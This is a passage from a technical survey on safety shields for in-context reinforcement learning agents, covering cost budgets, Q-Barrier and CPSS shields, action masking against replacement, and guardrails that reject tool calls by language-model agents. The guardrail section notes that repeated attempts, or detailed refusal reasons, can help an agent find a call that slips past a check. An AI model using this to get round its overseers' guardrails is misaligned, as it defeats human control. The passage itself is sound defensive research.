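| HalfCheetah | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
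| Ant | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

"Safe AD" is the distilled student alone. PointGoal and CarGoal are the two SafeDarkMujoco robots, and their return is the share of episodes that reach the goal. A-Lag lowered the mean cost in all five environments, usually with some loss of return. But the result depends on the training data. When the researchers varied the share of histories from a strong teacher, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 cases. With the ant, A-Lag's cost was already lower before the price had any effect, and the price then raised that cost.

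The last two columns show why mean cost is a poor summary of safety. With the cheetah, A-Lag had a slightly lower mean cost but went over budget more often. With the ant, it went over budget about half as often, but by an average of 12 instead of 6, so the average excess over all episodes was about the same. SCARED's evaluation included the highest episode cost but averaged it over tasks, which can hide a large overrun on one task. Kwon and colleagues did not test SCARED against the improved student, so it is unclear how much of its original advantage remains.

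### Hazards the agent finds by touching them

All these agents learn about hazards by running into them. Suppose the goal in SafeDarkRoom is in a corner and the agent moves one cell at a time, horizontally or vertically. The shortest route from the centre then crosses seven other cells. If the 25 obstacles were placed at random among the remaining 79 cells, an agent with an empty context would hit about two of them on the way. With a budget of 1, it could not go straight to the corner in its first episode and still stay within budget on average. It would have to leave part of the search for later episodes, when the context shows which cells to avoid.

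Pretraining can teach an agent where hazards usually are, but this may mislead it on a new task. An agent trained on centre-oriented layouts has reason to expect fewer obstacles near the edge, where the test puts them. SCARED's falling cost suggests that it corrects such expectations in context, but it does so by colliding with obstacles. That is acceptable when a collision costs 1 out of a budget of 10. If one collision would destroy the robot, the designers need a budget of zero, and an agent that can detect hazards only by touch has no safe way to explore.

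The remaining budget also does not limit any single action. It is only an input to the network, and a trained network may still choose an action with a cost of 5 when only 2 remain. SCARED's cost critic could in principle flag such an action, but it is used only to train the policy, not after deployment. A-Lag does use predicted costs after deployment, but it only makes high-cost actions less likely. In DarkRoom, where λ is at most 1, two otherwise equally likely actions with predicted costs of 0 and 1 (in the method's scaled units) have probabilities of 73% and 27% when λ is at its maximum. A-Lag also predicts cost only for the next step, so it does not penalize an action that leads to unavoidable cost two steps later. Moeini and colleagues recommend human oversight and additional safety mechanisms, particularly where the cost function may not include every hazard.

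In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) define a safety value over the physical state and the agent's belief about which task it faces. This value is the probability of avoiding unsafe regions forever. It satisfies a Bellman equation, so an agent can learn it across training tasks. They use it both to constrain training and to filter actions. For a frozen in-context learner with a cost budget, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a filter based on each action's predicted future cost.

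## Checking each action against the remaining cost budget

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* adds a check on individual actions to SCARED, which has none. Before each action, the Q-Barrier shield predicts the future cost of each available option, compares it with the remaining budget B, and shifts probability away from options predicted to exceed the budget. The weights of both the agent and the shield stay frozen.

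### From the context to a safety margin

An encoder compresses the context H and the current state s into a vector z. Two small networks then map z to two vectors of equal length, z_p and z_w. The policy uses z_p to propose actions, and the cost critics take z_w as input. This separation is meant to reduce interference between learning to act and learning to predict.

During pretraining, another network learns to predict the next z_w, the reward and the immediate cost from z_w and an action. Its prediction errors also update the encoder, which helps z retain information about hazards. After deployment, the shield only evaluates the critics and does not use this network for simulation.

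There are four cost critics, each of which estimates the total cost from now until the end of the episode. The shield takes the highest estimate, Q⁺(z_w, a), so one critic that is too low cannot make an action look safe. The safety margin of an action, which the researchers call its barrier, is

b(a) = B − Q⁺(z_w, a).

A negative margin means that the agent is predicted to go over budget if it takes action a.

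### Soft and hard versions

The standard version of the shield is soft. It multiplies the policy's probability for each action by a factor that shrinks with the predicted overspend:

w(a) = π_θ(a | s, H) · exp(−[−b(a)]_+),

and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The hard version removes every action with a negative margin and rescales the rest. If no action is left, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

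Suppose that the remaining budget is 2 and the agent has three options:

| Action | Base probability | Predicted cost | Margin b | Weight w | Soft shield | Hard shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Straight | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | 0.184 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Right | 0.3 | 5 | −3 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0 |

The soft shield cuts the probability of going right from 30% to 4%, but it still picks an action with a negative margin half the time. The mean predicted cost falls from 3.2 to about 2.1, just above the budget. With a budget of 10, all three margins would be positive and the shield would not change the base probabilities. By contrast, A-Lag, the correction that Kwon and colleagues added to a distilled agent, penalizes each unit of predicted cost equally within an episode, whether 10 units of budget remain or 1.

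The exponential makes the soft shield sensitive to the unit of cost. The deployed version multiplies all costs by a fixed scale and inflates the remaining budget by a factor of 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment. With a factor of 1.25 and no rescaling, the two overspending actions in the example would have a combined probability of 62% instead of 50%. If the scale were 10, their combined probability would be less than 2%. The inflation also affects the hard version, which may then admit an action whose predicted cost is up to 25% or 50% above the actual remaining budget.

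A robot that can set its motors to any value in a range has infinitely many possible actions, so the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and reweights those instead of scoring every action. It leaves π_θ out of the weights in this case because likely actions already appear more often in the sample.

### The one-step margin theorem

Let V(z_w) be the lowest Q⁺ among the candidates in a state, so that B − V(z_w) is the best margin available there. The theorem gives a lower limit on the best margin after the next step:

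next best margin ≥ b(a) − Δ − L·ε.

Δ is the critic's Bellman error, the amount by which an action's predicted cost falls short of its immediate cost plus the lowest predicted cost from the state the agent is expected to reach. ε is the largest error in predicting the next z_w, and L is the most that Q⁺ can change per unit of change in z_w.

The proof is bookkeeping. After an action with actual cost C, the budget is B − C and the best margin is B − C − V(z′), where z′ is the actual next vector. If f is the predicted one, this equals

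b(a) + [Q⁺(z_w, a) − C − V(f)] + [V(f) − V(z′)].

The first bracket is at least −Δ by definition, and the second is at least −L·ε. Suppose the agent in the example goes left with a margin of 1. The action costs 1 immediately, and the critics predict at least 0.4 more from the expected next state, so Δ is 0.4. If L·ε is 0.1, the next best margin is at least 0.5.

If there were no errors and no budget inflation, and the shield used the hard rule, this would give an induction like the one behind the safety filter theorem. Each action that passes would lead to a state where another action passes, and the episode would end within budget. The paper says that its theorem does not certify closed-loop safety, the safety of the agent and shield running together. The theorem concerns an action already selected, and the soft shield can select one with a negative margin. The two error terms also come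 from trained networks, and training does not guarantee that they are small.

A second result bounds the cost of a whole episode. If the best margin at the start is not negative, the actual cost exceeds the budget by at most the sum of the Bellman errors, prediction errors and selection gaps over all steps. A selection gap is the difference in predicted cost between the chosen action and the lowest-cost candidate. In the example it averages about 1.1 under the soft shield, so thirty such steps would allow the cost to exceed a budget of 2 by 32. The bound shows which errors and choices can cause an overrun, but it is far too loose to use for setting a budget.

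The researchers measured related errors in the five test environments. A discounted version of the critics' Bellman condition held on about 90% of steps in three of them, but on only 72% in SafeDarkRoom and 71% with the cheetah. Taking the maximum of the four critics instead of their mean raised this share in three environments and slightly lowered it in two. This pessimism raises every estimate, including those for the next state, so it does not automatically remove the shortfall.

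### Results against SCARED

The tests used the five environments from the SCARED experiments, with 100 cost budgets in each. In SafeDarkRoom, the mean return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the mean cost fell by 47%, from 1.66 to 0.87. In SafetyAnt, the task with the four-legged robot and a hidden speed limit, the return rose by 31% and the cost fell by 74%.

The two navigating robots did worse at first. In SafetyPoint, the shielded agent had a higher cost than SCARED until the third episode, and in SafetyCar until the second. From then on its cost was 25% and 20% lower. Those later savings hardly show up in the averages over whole deployments and all budgets:

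| Environment | Change in return from SCARED | Change in mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54% | −44% |
| SafetyPoint | +36% | −2% |
| SafetyCar | +10% | −1% |
| SafetyAnt | +31% | −74% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | −39% | −81% |

The early costs matter because the Q-Barrier objective is weaker than SCARED's. Moeini and colleagues require the expected cost to stay within budget in every episode, while the Q-Barrier objective only requires this of the average over episodes. An agent that exceeds the budget in its first episode can still meet the Q-Barrier objective by staying far enough below it in later ones. The average is therefore the wrong measure if the damage from the first episode is permanent.

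Agents exceeded the average budget only when it was near zero. At that level, a small error in the critics is larger than the entire budget, and the soft shield still assigns some probability to every action. Operators are also most likely to want a guarantee when the budget is this small.

The exception on return is SafetyHalfCheetah, where the shield cut the mean cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but the return fell from 253 to 154. The researchers link the drop in return to prediction errors in z_w, which were at least five times as large in this environment as in any other.

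### How much of the gain comes from the shield

SCARED's mean cost in SafeDarkRoom was 1.66, while the budgets ranged from 1 to 15. Most of its episodes were probably within budget already, so preventing overspending cannot explain the whole improvement. The experiments with parts removed point to a second cause:

| Version in SafeDarkRoom | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
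| Prediction training, no barrier | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Barrier, no prediction training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Both, with one critic | 0.770 | 1.240 |
| Both, with four critics | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Training the encoder to predict what happens next produced two thirds of the gain in return without any shield. Only the combination of this training and the shield lowered the cost; neither did so alone. A shield added to an existing agent might achieve less than these results suggest, because here the agent and the shield trained together. In SafeDarkRoom, the soft shield was also active while the agent collected its training data.

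The researchers also compared the barrier with a penalty on all predicted cost, regardless of the remaining budget. At the standard strength, the barrier gave a return of 0.77 and the penalty 0.63, at similar costs. At five times that strength, the penalty had the higher return (0.43 against 0.38) but also the higher cost, so neither rule was better at both strengths.

The hard and soft shields performed about equally well in most environments. Hard filtering slightly lowered both cost and return in SafeDarkRoom but raised both with the cheetah. The hard rule is therefore not always safer, because a small error in a critic can move an action across the threshold.

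Outside the cheetah environment, the soft shield seldom behaved as it does in the three-action example. While budget remained, it executed an action with a negative margin against the inflated budget in fewer than 3% of decisions, compared with 22.5% in the cheetah environment. Most of the cheetah's negative-margin actions were forced, because none of the eight candidates passed in about 21% of its decisions.

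Sampling sixteen candidates instead of one raised the share of the cheetah's decisions with at least one passing candidate only from 78.5% to 79.5%. All the candidates come from the same policy, so if that policy favors running too fast, the extra candidates do too. Varying the number between 4 and 32 made little difference to the navigating robots. In the two velocity environments, larger samples tended to raise both return and cost, most clearly under the hard rule. The researchers kept eight candidates in every environment as a cautious default.

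### A critic that reads the context

By the test used for other monitors, the Q-Barrier critics are policy-dependent. Their training target is the immediate cost plus the predicted cost of the action that the agent's own policy would take next:

target = C + γ · max_j Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′, H′) · Q_j(z′_w, a′),

where γ is 0.999, j runs over two randomly drawn critics, and C is the observed cost. The target contains π and no minimum over actions, so it belongs to the Q^π family and not to Q*.

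Because the critics also take H as input, they can avoid the stale estimates that a state-only critic gives for the robot at the fork. However, they are trained to estimate costs for the agent without its shield. Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the unshielded agent would take the costly branch with probability 0.8. The critic gives "advance" a cost of 8, a margin of −6, so the shield makes the move very unlikely. But if the robot did advance, the shield would act again at the fork and cut the probability of the costly branch to about 0.1%, so the true expected cost of advancing is near 0.01. An accurate critic of the unshielded agent thus makes the shield too cautious. This may contribute to the cheetah's lost return, although the ant faces the same kind of task and shows no such loss.

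No experiment removed H from the critics alone, so the benefit of letting them read the context is unmeasured. The researchers did test contexts longer than those seen in training. In SafeDarkRoom, they compared a version trained on sequences of about 10 episodes with one trained on about 50. At the tenth episode, the 10-episode version was ahead, with a cost of 1.1 against 2.4. At the fiftieth, its cost had risen to 4.7 and its return had fallen to 0.53, while the 50-episode version had a cost of 0.6 and a return of 0.98.

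Limiting the length of the context did not solve this. The SafetyPoint and SafetyCar agents trained on sequences of about 20 episodes. The researchers then ran them for 100 episodes, showing them only the most recent 1,500 steps, the length used in training. In SafetyPoint, the mean cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100. In SafetyCar, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. A late window differs from an early one of the same length because it contains the record of an experienced agent and no longer includes the exploration at the start.

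These runs do not show how much of the failure came from the policy and how much from the critics. The two share an encoder, so a context that causes errors in one may cause errors in the other at the same time. A shield is most valuable when its errors are independent of the agent's. Sharing an encoder reduces that independence, but it lets the critics use what the agent has learned.

### Turning the budget into a limit for each step

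A simpler shield needs no prediction of the agent's behavior. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides what is left of the budget by the number of steps left. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS) executes an action only if its immediate cost is at most

τ = g · R / n,

where R is the remaining budget, n is the number of remaining steps, and g is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to n.) Otherwise the shield executes a fallback action.

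If every executed action respects its limit, the total cost stays within budget. An action that costs at most R/n leaves at least R − R/n for the other n − 1 steps, which is again at least R/n per step, so R never becomes negative. Tomashevskiy proves the result under the extra condition that the limits add up to no more than the budget. The argument from R/n doesn't need this condition, which fails when an agent uses little of its budget. For example, if the agent incurs no cost for 50 steps and g stays at 1, the limits add up to 4.5 times the budget.

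The same arithmetic shows that R/n cannot fall while every action stays within its limit. The CPSS shield therefore tightens only through g, or after an action has cost more than the shield allowed, although the paper describes it as tightening when the budget runs down.

Splitting the budget evenly across the remaining steps suits costs that come in small amounts. Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 10 and the episode has 30 steps. The per-step limit starts at one third, so CPSS blocks every collision it can foresee until only 10 steps remain, even though the budget allows ten collisions at any point in the episode. Q-Barrier would let the agent incur cost early to take a shortcut, as long as the predicted total stays within the budget.

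CPSS also checks only the cost of the next step. The proof assumes that every state has an action whose cost is within the limit, but an agent can steer into a state that has none. For example, if the cart is at speed 3 with five free cells ahead, holding its speed has no immediate cost, so CPSS allows it, but the cart can then no longer avoid the wall. A critic that predicts the cost of the whole episode could in principle flag the move.

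Tomashevskiy tested CPSS in four simulated driving tasks with a deep Q-network, which had learned by updating its weights, not in context. The mean collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The shielded agent was compared only with the same agent unshielded, so the experiment does not show whether dividing up the budget works better than a fixed limit. The benefit was smaller in the merging task with the strongest changes in traffic, where the collision rate was 2.5% without the shield and 2.0% with it.

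A one-step check is enough to keep an agent within budget when it knows each action's cost in advance and can always do nothing at no cost. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints (2025)* describes a shield for this case, which replaces any action that would exceed the remaining budget with no action. The shield in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response (2026)* is weaker because it blocks costly actions only after a budget is exhausted, so an action with a cost of 5 can still pass when 1 is left.

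### Budgets when outcomes are random

The best-continuation value Q*(s, a) is the lowest cost at which the agent can still finish after taking action a in state s, so a check based on it does not depend on the agent's policy. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, allow an action if Q*(s, a) fits within the remaining budget. Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs then keeps the total within the limit if the environment is deterministic, but not if it is random.

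Suppose an action has zero cost and leads with equal probability to a good state, from which the agent can finish at no further cost, or a bad state, from which finishing costs at least 4. Q* is 2, so the action fits a budget of 2. In the bad state, the agent incurs a cost of 4. In the good state, it still has a budget of 2 and may use all of it. If it does, the average cost is 3, which exceeds the original budget even though the agent went over budget only in the bad state, where it couldn't avoid doing so.

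Brahmanage and Kumar correct this by changing the budget after each step. Without discounting, the new budget is

δ′ = V*(s′) + δ − Q*(s, a),

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. In the example, the budget becomes 4 in the bad state and 0 in the good one, and the average cost stays at 2. Since Q*(s, a) is the immediate cost plus the average of V*(s′), the cost of a step plus the average new budget always equals the old budget. No admitted action can make the budget negative, so the expected total cost never exceeds the original δ.

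This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the admitted actions, so it also covers an in-context learner. Brahmanage and Kumar applied it to agents trained on recorded data and found that, in a random grid world, the agents earned only slightly less reward than the best possible policy. The guarantee applies only to the average, so an unlucky agent may still use twice the budget, as in the bad state.

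*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also uses expected costs but adjusts probabilities instead of removing actions. Its shield mixes the agent's policy with the lowest-cost action until the average cost fits the budget. If the three predicted costs in the earlier table were best-continuation values, the shield would put a weight of 0.55 on going left and 0.45 on the original policy. This would give probabilities of 0.64, 0.23 and 0.14, and a mean cost of exactly 2. The soft Q-Barrier shield came close to that mean only by coincidence, because its formula is not designed to produce any particular average. *ProSh* also proves a limit on the expected cost that holds throughout training and depends on the critic's accuracy.

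A designer can also divide up a limit on the probability of failure. *RECREG (2026)* gives each step its own risk allowance, and the allowances add up to at most the total risk the designer accepts. The shield admits the agent's action only if a safe fallback policy, taking over afterwards, would keep the risk of failure below that step's allowance. In the earlier example, the action fails 1% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. With a total allowance of 2%, the shield could admit that action once, but not the hundred times that a fixed threshold would permit.

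All three methods need an estimate of the lowest cost or risk still achievable, and for an in-context learner that figure depends on hazards the agent has not yet found. In SafeDarkRoom, Q* for a known layout would reveal where every obstacle is, but a critic that has only the context can at best average over the layouts that fit what the agent has seen.

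## Masking unsafe actions or replacing them after the choice

A shield can block an unsafe action before or after the agent chooses it. The hard version of the Q-Barrier shield removes unsafe actions from the agent's options, while CPSS lets the agent choose and then executes a fallback if the choice is unsafe. Neither method executes the unsafe action, but they leave different entries in the context H, which an in-context learner uses to choose later actions.

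### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues call the two arrangements preemptive and post-posed shielding. A preemptive shield, or mask, first checks which actions are safe in state s. If the agent has a finite list of actions, the mask sets the probability of every unsafe one to zero and divides the others by their sum:

π_mask(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_{safe a′} π(a′ | s).

A post-posed shield checks only the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement can be a fixed fallback such as braking, a random safe action, or the safe action closest to the agent's choice (projection).

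Take the cart at speed 2 with four free cells ahead. It can brake or hold its speed and still stop in time. If it accelerates, it will be at speed 3 with one free cell left, and it needs three. Suppose the agent's own policy favors accelerating:

| | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| With a mask | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Random safe substitute | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
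| Nearest safe substitute (projection) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Braking as the substitute | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

All four methods prevent the crash. The mask keeps the probabilities of the two remaining actions at a ratio of three to one. Random substitution makes the agent explore more than its own policy would, and projection moves all the blocked probability to the safe action nearest the unsafe one.

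Projection is most useful for machines whose motors accept any value in a range. The shield then solves an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖â − a‖ subject to â being safe in s,

where a is the proposed action and â the executed one. In one common version, the constraint limits how fast the safety margin may shrink, and the limit tightens to zero at the edge of the safe set. Another version searches for a whole sequence of actions that begins close to a and ends in a set where the system can stay safe.

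*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports two practical problems with projection. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so the shield needed a fallback anyway. Projection also tends to take the system to the edge of the safe set, so a few unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with hardly any safe actions.

Masking is difficult with continuous actions because nobody can list them all. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for it and proposed one that scales the full range of commands down to the safe range. If a motor accepts values from −1 to 1 and only −0.5 to 0.5 is safe, the method halves every command, so 0.8 becomes 0.4. It also turns 0.4, which was already safe, into 0.2. The same command therefore has different effects in states with different safe ranges, which makes a record of commands harder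 to learn from. The method also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range.

### A benchmark from 2022

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They computed one safe set in advance for each task and used it for all three methods, so the methods differed only in how they handled unsafe actions. They trained agents with five reinforcement learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each. All the agents learned by updating their weights.

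Every shielded agent stayed safe during and after training. Without a shield, three of the five algorithms produced quadrotor agents with violation rates of about 95%. The table gives the mean reward of the shielded quadrotor agents after training (higher is better). Replacement actions were random safe actions.

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
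| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

(With SAC, the fifth algorithm, replacement also did better than projection, at −0.15 against −0.20.)

Replacement performed best on average, but projection did better with one algorithm and masking with another. Some of the differences are smaller than the spread between runs, which reached 0.16. Masking was also disadvantaged in the continuous tasks, where it could use only the simple squeezing method. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a general ranking, and Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex tasks.

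*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that makes both placements easier to use. It computes the risk of every action in every state of a model before training starts and, like other probabilistic shields, blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Users can attach the shield as a mask or as a replacement step. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the mask leaves only the least risky ones.

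TempestPy's users can also choose the substitute action, such as the safe action with the highest estimated reward. Pranger and Könighofer note that masking requires a learning algorithm that supports it, while replacement works with any algorithm but may bias what it learns. Their experiments compare masked agents with unshielded ones, so they don't show whether masking or replacement is better.

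### Which action earned the reward?

When a shield replaces an action, the training software needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward, the one the agent proposed or the one the shield executed. Krasowski and colleagues tried four such rules. The table shows the results for the quadrotor with random replacement and two of the algorithms, PPO with discrete actions and TD3.

| What the algorithm learned from | PPO reward | PPO interventions | TD3 reward | TD3 interventions |
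|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Proposed action, with a penalty if unsafe | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Two entries: executed action, and proposed action with penalty | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

When PPO learned from the executed actions, including the shield's substitutes, the trained agent still needed the shield on 82% of steps. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the shield's substitutes do not. TD3 can learn from actions that another policy chose, and it did slightly better when it learned from executed actions.

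The penalty worked best on average across all five algorithms. Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite in a grid world where a robot had to avoid another moving agent. The robot found the best path only when it received no penalty and submitted three ranked actions at each step, so that the shield could execute the first safe one.

A frozen in-context learner has no such training updates after deployment. But the software that writes its context faces the same decision, and the agent reads the result before its very next action. There are four main options:

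- log the proposed action with the reward that followed;
- log the executed action with that reward;
- log both actions, with a flag that marks the intervention;
- use a mask, so that the agent's choice and the executed action are the same and there is no substitution to log.

Suppose the cart's agent proposes to accelerate at speed 2 and the shield brakes instead. If the software logs the proposal, the context contains a step in which accelerating reduced the speed from 2 to 1. This is false as a description of the cart, though it correctly describes the cart and shield together. In general, replacement gives the agent a modified world with transition probabilities

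p_shield(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if a is safe, and otherwise Σ_ã ρ(ã | s) p(s′ | s, ã),

where ρ(ã | s) is the probability that the shield picks the substitute ã. An agent can learn to act well in this modified world as long as the shield stays the same. If an adaptive shield relaxes its limits, the old entries describe a combination that no longer exists.

Logging executed actions avoids this and can also help the agent. Under the hot-water tank's three-second rule, for example, an agent with the real valve settings in its context can work out when the valve may change again, which it could not do from its own overruled proposals alone.

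But such a log doesn't show that the shield intervened, and it records the shield's choices as the agent's own. An agent pretrained by algorithm distillation has learned to continue histories, so a context full of fallback braking might lead it to brake more often. This is a guess based on how the agent was trained, not a measured effect.

### An illustration with two arms

A small calculation with a textbook bandit algorithm, not a trained network, shows how much the choice of log can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Arm B is unsafe, so whenever the agent chooses it, the shield pulls A instead.

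The agent uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the payout rate of each arm, draws one rate from each distribution and proposes the arm with the higher draw. At first, all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After w wins and l losses on an arm, its distribution is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l), with a mean of (1 + w)/(2 + w + l).

Suppose the agent's first ten proposals are all arm B, and the shield replaces each with arm A, which pays out on six of the ten pulls. With a mask, the agent chooses A itself all ten times and gets the same payouts.

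| Log | Mean estimate for A | Mean estimate for B | Chance that the agent proposes B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1/2 | 7/12 | 58% |
| Executed action | 7/12 | 1/2 | 42% |
| Both, with each block counted as a loss for B | 7/12 | 1/12 | 0.2% |
| Mask | 7/12 | 1/2 | 0% |

In the first row, the agent has learned from A's rewards that B gives high rewards. If it starts with an empty context, it will propose B half the time on average for as long as it runs, because both arms have the same rewards in its log.

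In the second row, B is still completely unknown. A draw from B's uniform distribution exceeds a given rate x with probability 1 − x, so it exceeds the draw from A with probability 1 − 7/12, or about 42%. More experience lowers this probability only slightly, to about 40% as the estimate for A settles at 0.6, so the shield still has to intervene on about four steps out of ten.

If each block is logged as a loss, the agent quickly becomes less likely to propose B. With A's record held at six payouts in ten, the chance of proposing B falls to 19% after one block, 10% after two and 5% after three. But if the shield later reclassifies B as safe, this agent would at first try it on only 0.2% of steps, compared with 42% for the masked agent. Logging blocks as losses therefore suits actions that are always unsafe, but masking is better for actions that may become safe later.

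Masking alone does not make the shield's errors less dangerous. Suppose the shield wrongly passes B in one check out of a thousand, at random. If the shield replaces actions after the choice and the log contains the executed actions, the agent proposes B on about 400 steps in a thousand, and about 0.4 of those 400 proposals get through. With a mask, B wrongly becomes available on about one step in a thousand, and the agent then takes it with a probability of about 0.4, so the risk is the same. The risk falls only if the agent learns to avoid B, as it does when blocks count as losses.

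Costs raise the same problem. If the software logs the proposed action B after the shield replaces it with A, it records A's cost next to B. The context could then hold hundreds of entries in which B appears harmless. If the shield then failed and permitted every action, the agent would have good reason to choose B.

The experiments with SCARED, safe algorithm distillation and the Q-Barrier shield did not compare these logs, so they don't show whether a trained in-context learner would behave like this Thompson sampler. A network may also be unable to use a flag, because its weights are frozen and it can treat a flagged block as a bad sign only if it learned to do so in pretraining.

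### Refusals that a language model reads

A guardrail for a language-model agent usually has to act after the model chooses an action, because nobody can list every tool call the model might write. When the guardrail rejects a call, it can return a message instead of the tool's result. The context then contains both the rejected call and the refusal, which the model reads before its next attempt.

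Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested such refusals on simulated airline customer service. The model must follow written rules, but the tools do not enforce them. For example, the cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even if the rules forbid it. In 78% of the failed runs, the database ended up wrong although no tool reported an error.

The researchers added four deterministic checks, which they call gates. Each is a short program that reads the proposed call and the database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. With GPT-4o mini, an older small model, the success rate over 250 runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same increase, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the model would solve five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

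The increase came mainly from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate rejected at least one call. In those tasks, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The later model GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

A safety check can raise task success here because a forbidden call would put the database into the wrong state. Rejecting the call leaves the database intact, so the model can look for another way to complete the task. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents whose gates checked the database directly handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates succeeded at most once in 16.

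The study does not separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation. Reddy and colleagues say some of the improvement may come from the reason in the message, and they leave a comparison with uninformative refusals to later work. They also did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much.

A refusal also does not guarantee that the model will try a different action. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the gates and failed all five runs. Rejected calls that stay in the context might even encourage repetition, as stored programs did in the experiments by Kwon, Koh and colleagues, but the airline study did not test this.

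Wrong refusals enter the context too. None of the 161 calls that the cancellation gate rejected were part of the correct solution, but 40 of the 42 that the baggage gate rejected were. A model that accepts a wrong refusal may avoid the right action for the rest of the conversation. In a separate test with retail tasks, a programming error made the gates block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. These agents start each conversation afresh, but an in-context learner that keeps its record between episodes would also keep the wrong refusals.

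Repeated attempts also give a guardrail more chances to make a mistake. If it has an independent 2% chance of missing each new harmful attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. A limit of three attempts reduces this to 6%. A deterministic gate returns the same result for the same call and database state, so repeating a blocked call won't get it through. The model can still find a different call that no rule covers, and a detailed reason for the refusal may help it do so.

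### The case for each placement

The main practical argument for replacing unsafe actions after the choice is that the shield only needs to check the chosen action and have one safe alternative. A mask has to check every action before the agent chooses. This is easy for a robot with five moves, but an arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million combined actions, and checking them all at every step is rarely possible.

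If there are few enough states and actions, engineers can compute in advance which actions are safe in each state and look up the results. Otherwise, a mask may be able to verify only a few safe actions quickly. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent restricted to so few actions cannot explore properly or find the best action. As a compromise, the agent can rank its proposed actions, and the shield checks them in order until it finds a safe one. For language-model agents, a designer can mask whole tools and use a guardrail to check individual calls.

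Substitution also works with a finished agent that nobody can modify. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that such an agent doesn't need to know about the shield. An agent that learns in context doesn't need to know about it to stay safe either, but knowing matters more for its performance, because the shield's interventions affect the log it learns from.

A mask that the agent can see shows which actions are unsafe before the agent tries them. With five actions, it classifies all five at each step, while a flagged substitution identifies at most one unsafe action, and only after the agent's choice is rejected. In SafeDarkRoom, a mask from a shield that knew the layout could reveal every neighbouring obstacle before the agent hit any, and the agent could use this to plan a detour.

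A hidden mask changes the action probabilities without leaving a trace in the context. It might divert an agent heading for a goal behind an obstacle at the same cell again and again, with no record of the reason in the agent's log. Krasowski and colleagues list whether to tell agents about the mask as a topic for future research.

Showing the mask to the agent also has risks. The agent can see exactly where the shield's limits are, and if actions close to a limit earn more reward, it can learn to stay there. Errors in the shield's model do the most damage near these limits. The agent may also take permission as evidence that an action is safe, which is a mistake if the shield's model omits the relevant hazard.

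With either placement, designers can avoid some of these problems by pretraining the network with the shield on and the log format used after deployment. The network may then learn what a mask, flag or substitute means. The Q-Barrier experiments do not test this for substitutes, because the soft shield acts before the agent samples an action.

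## Predicting the next exploratory action

Masks and substitutes block or replace an unsafe action just before the agent takes it. Operators may want earlier warning, especially of exploratory actions, which an agent takes at least partly to gain information. Anyone who can run the frozen policy on the current context can compute the exact probability of each possible next action, but later actions also depend on observations the agent has not yet made.

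### One step ahead and two

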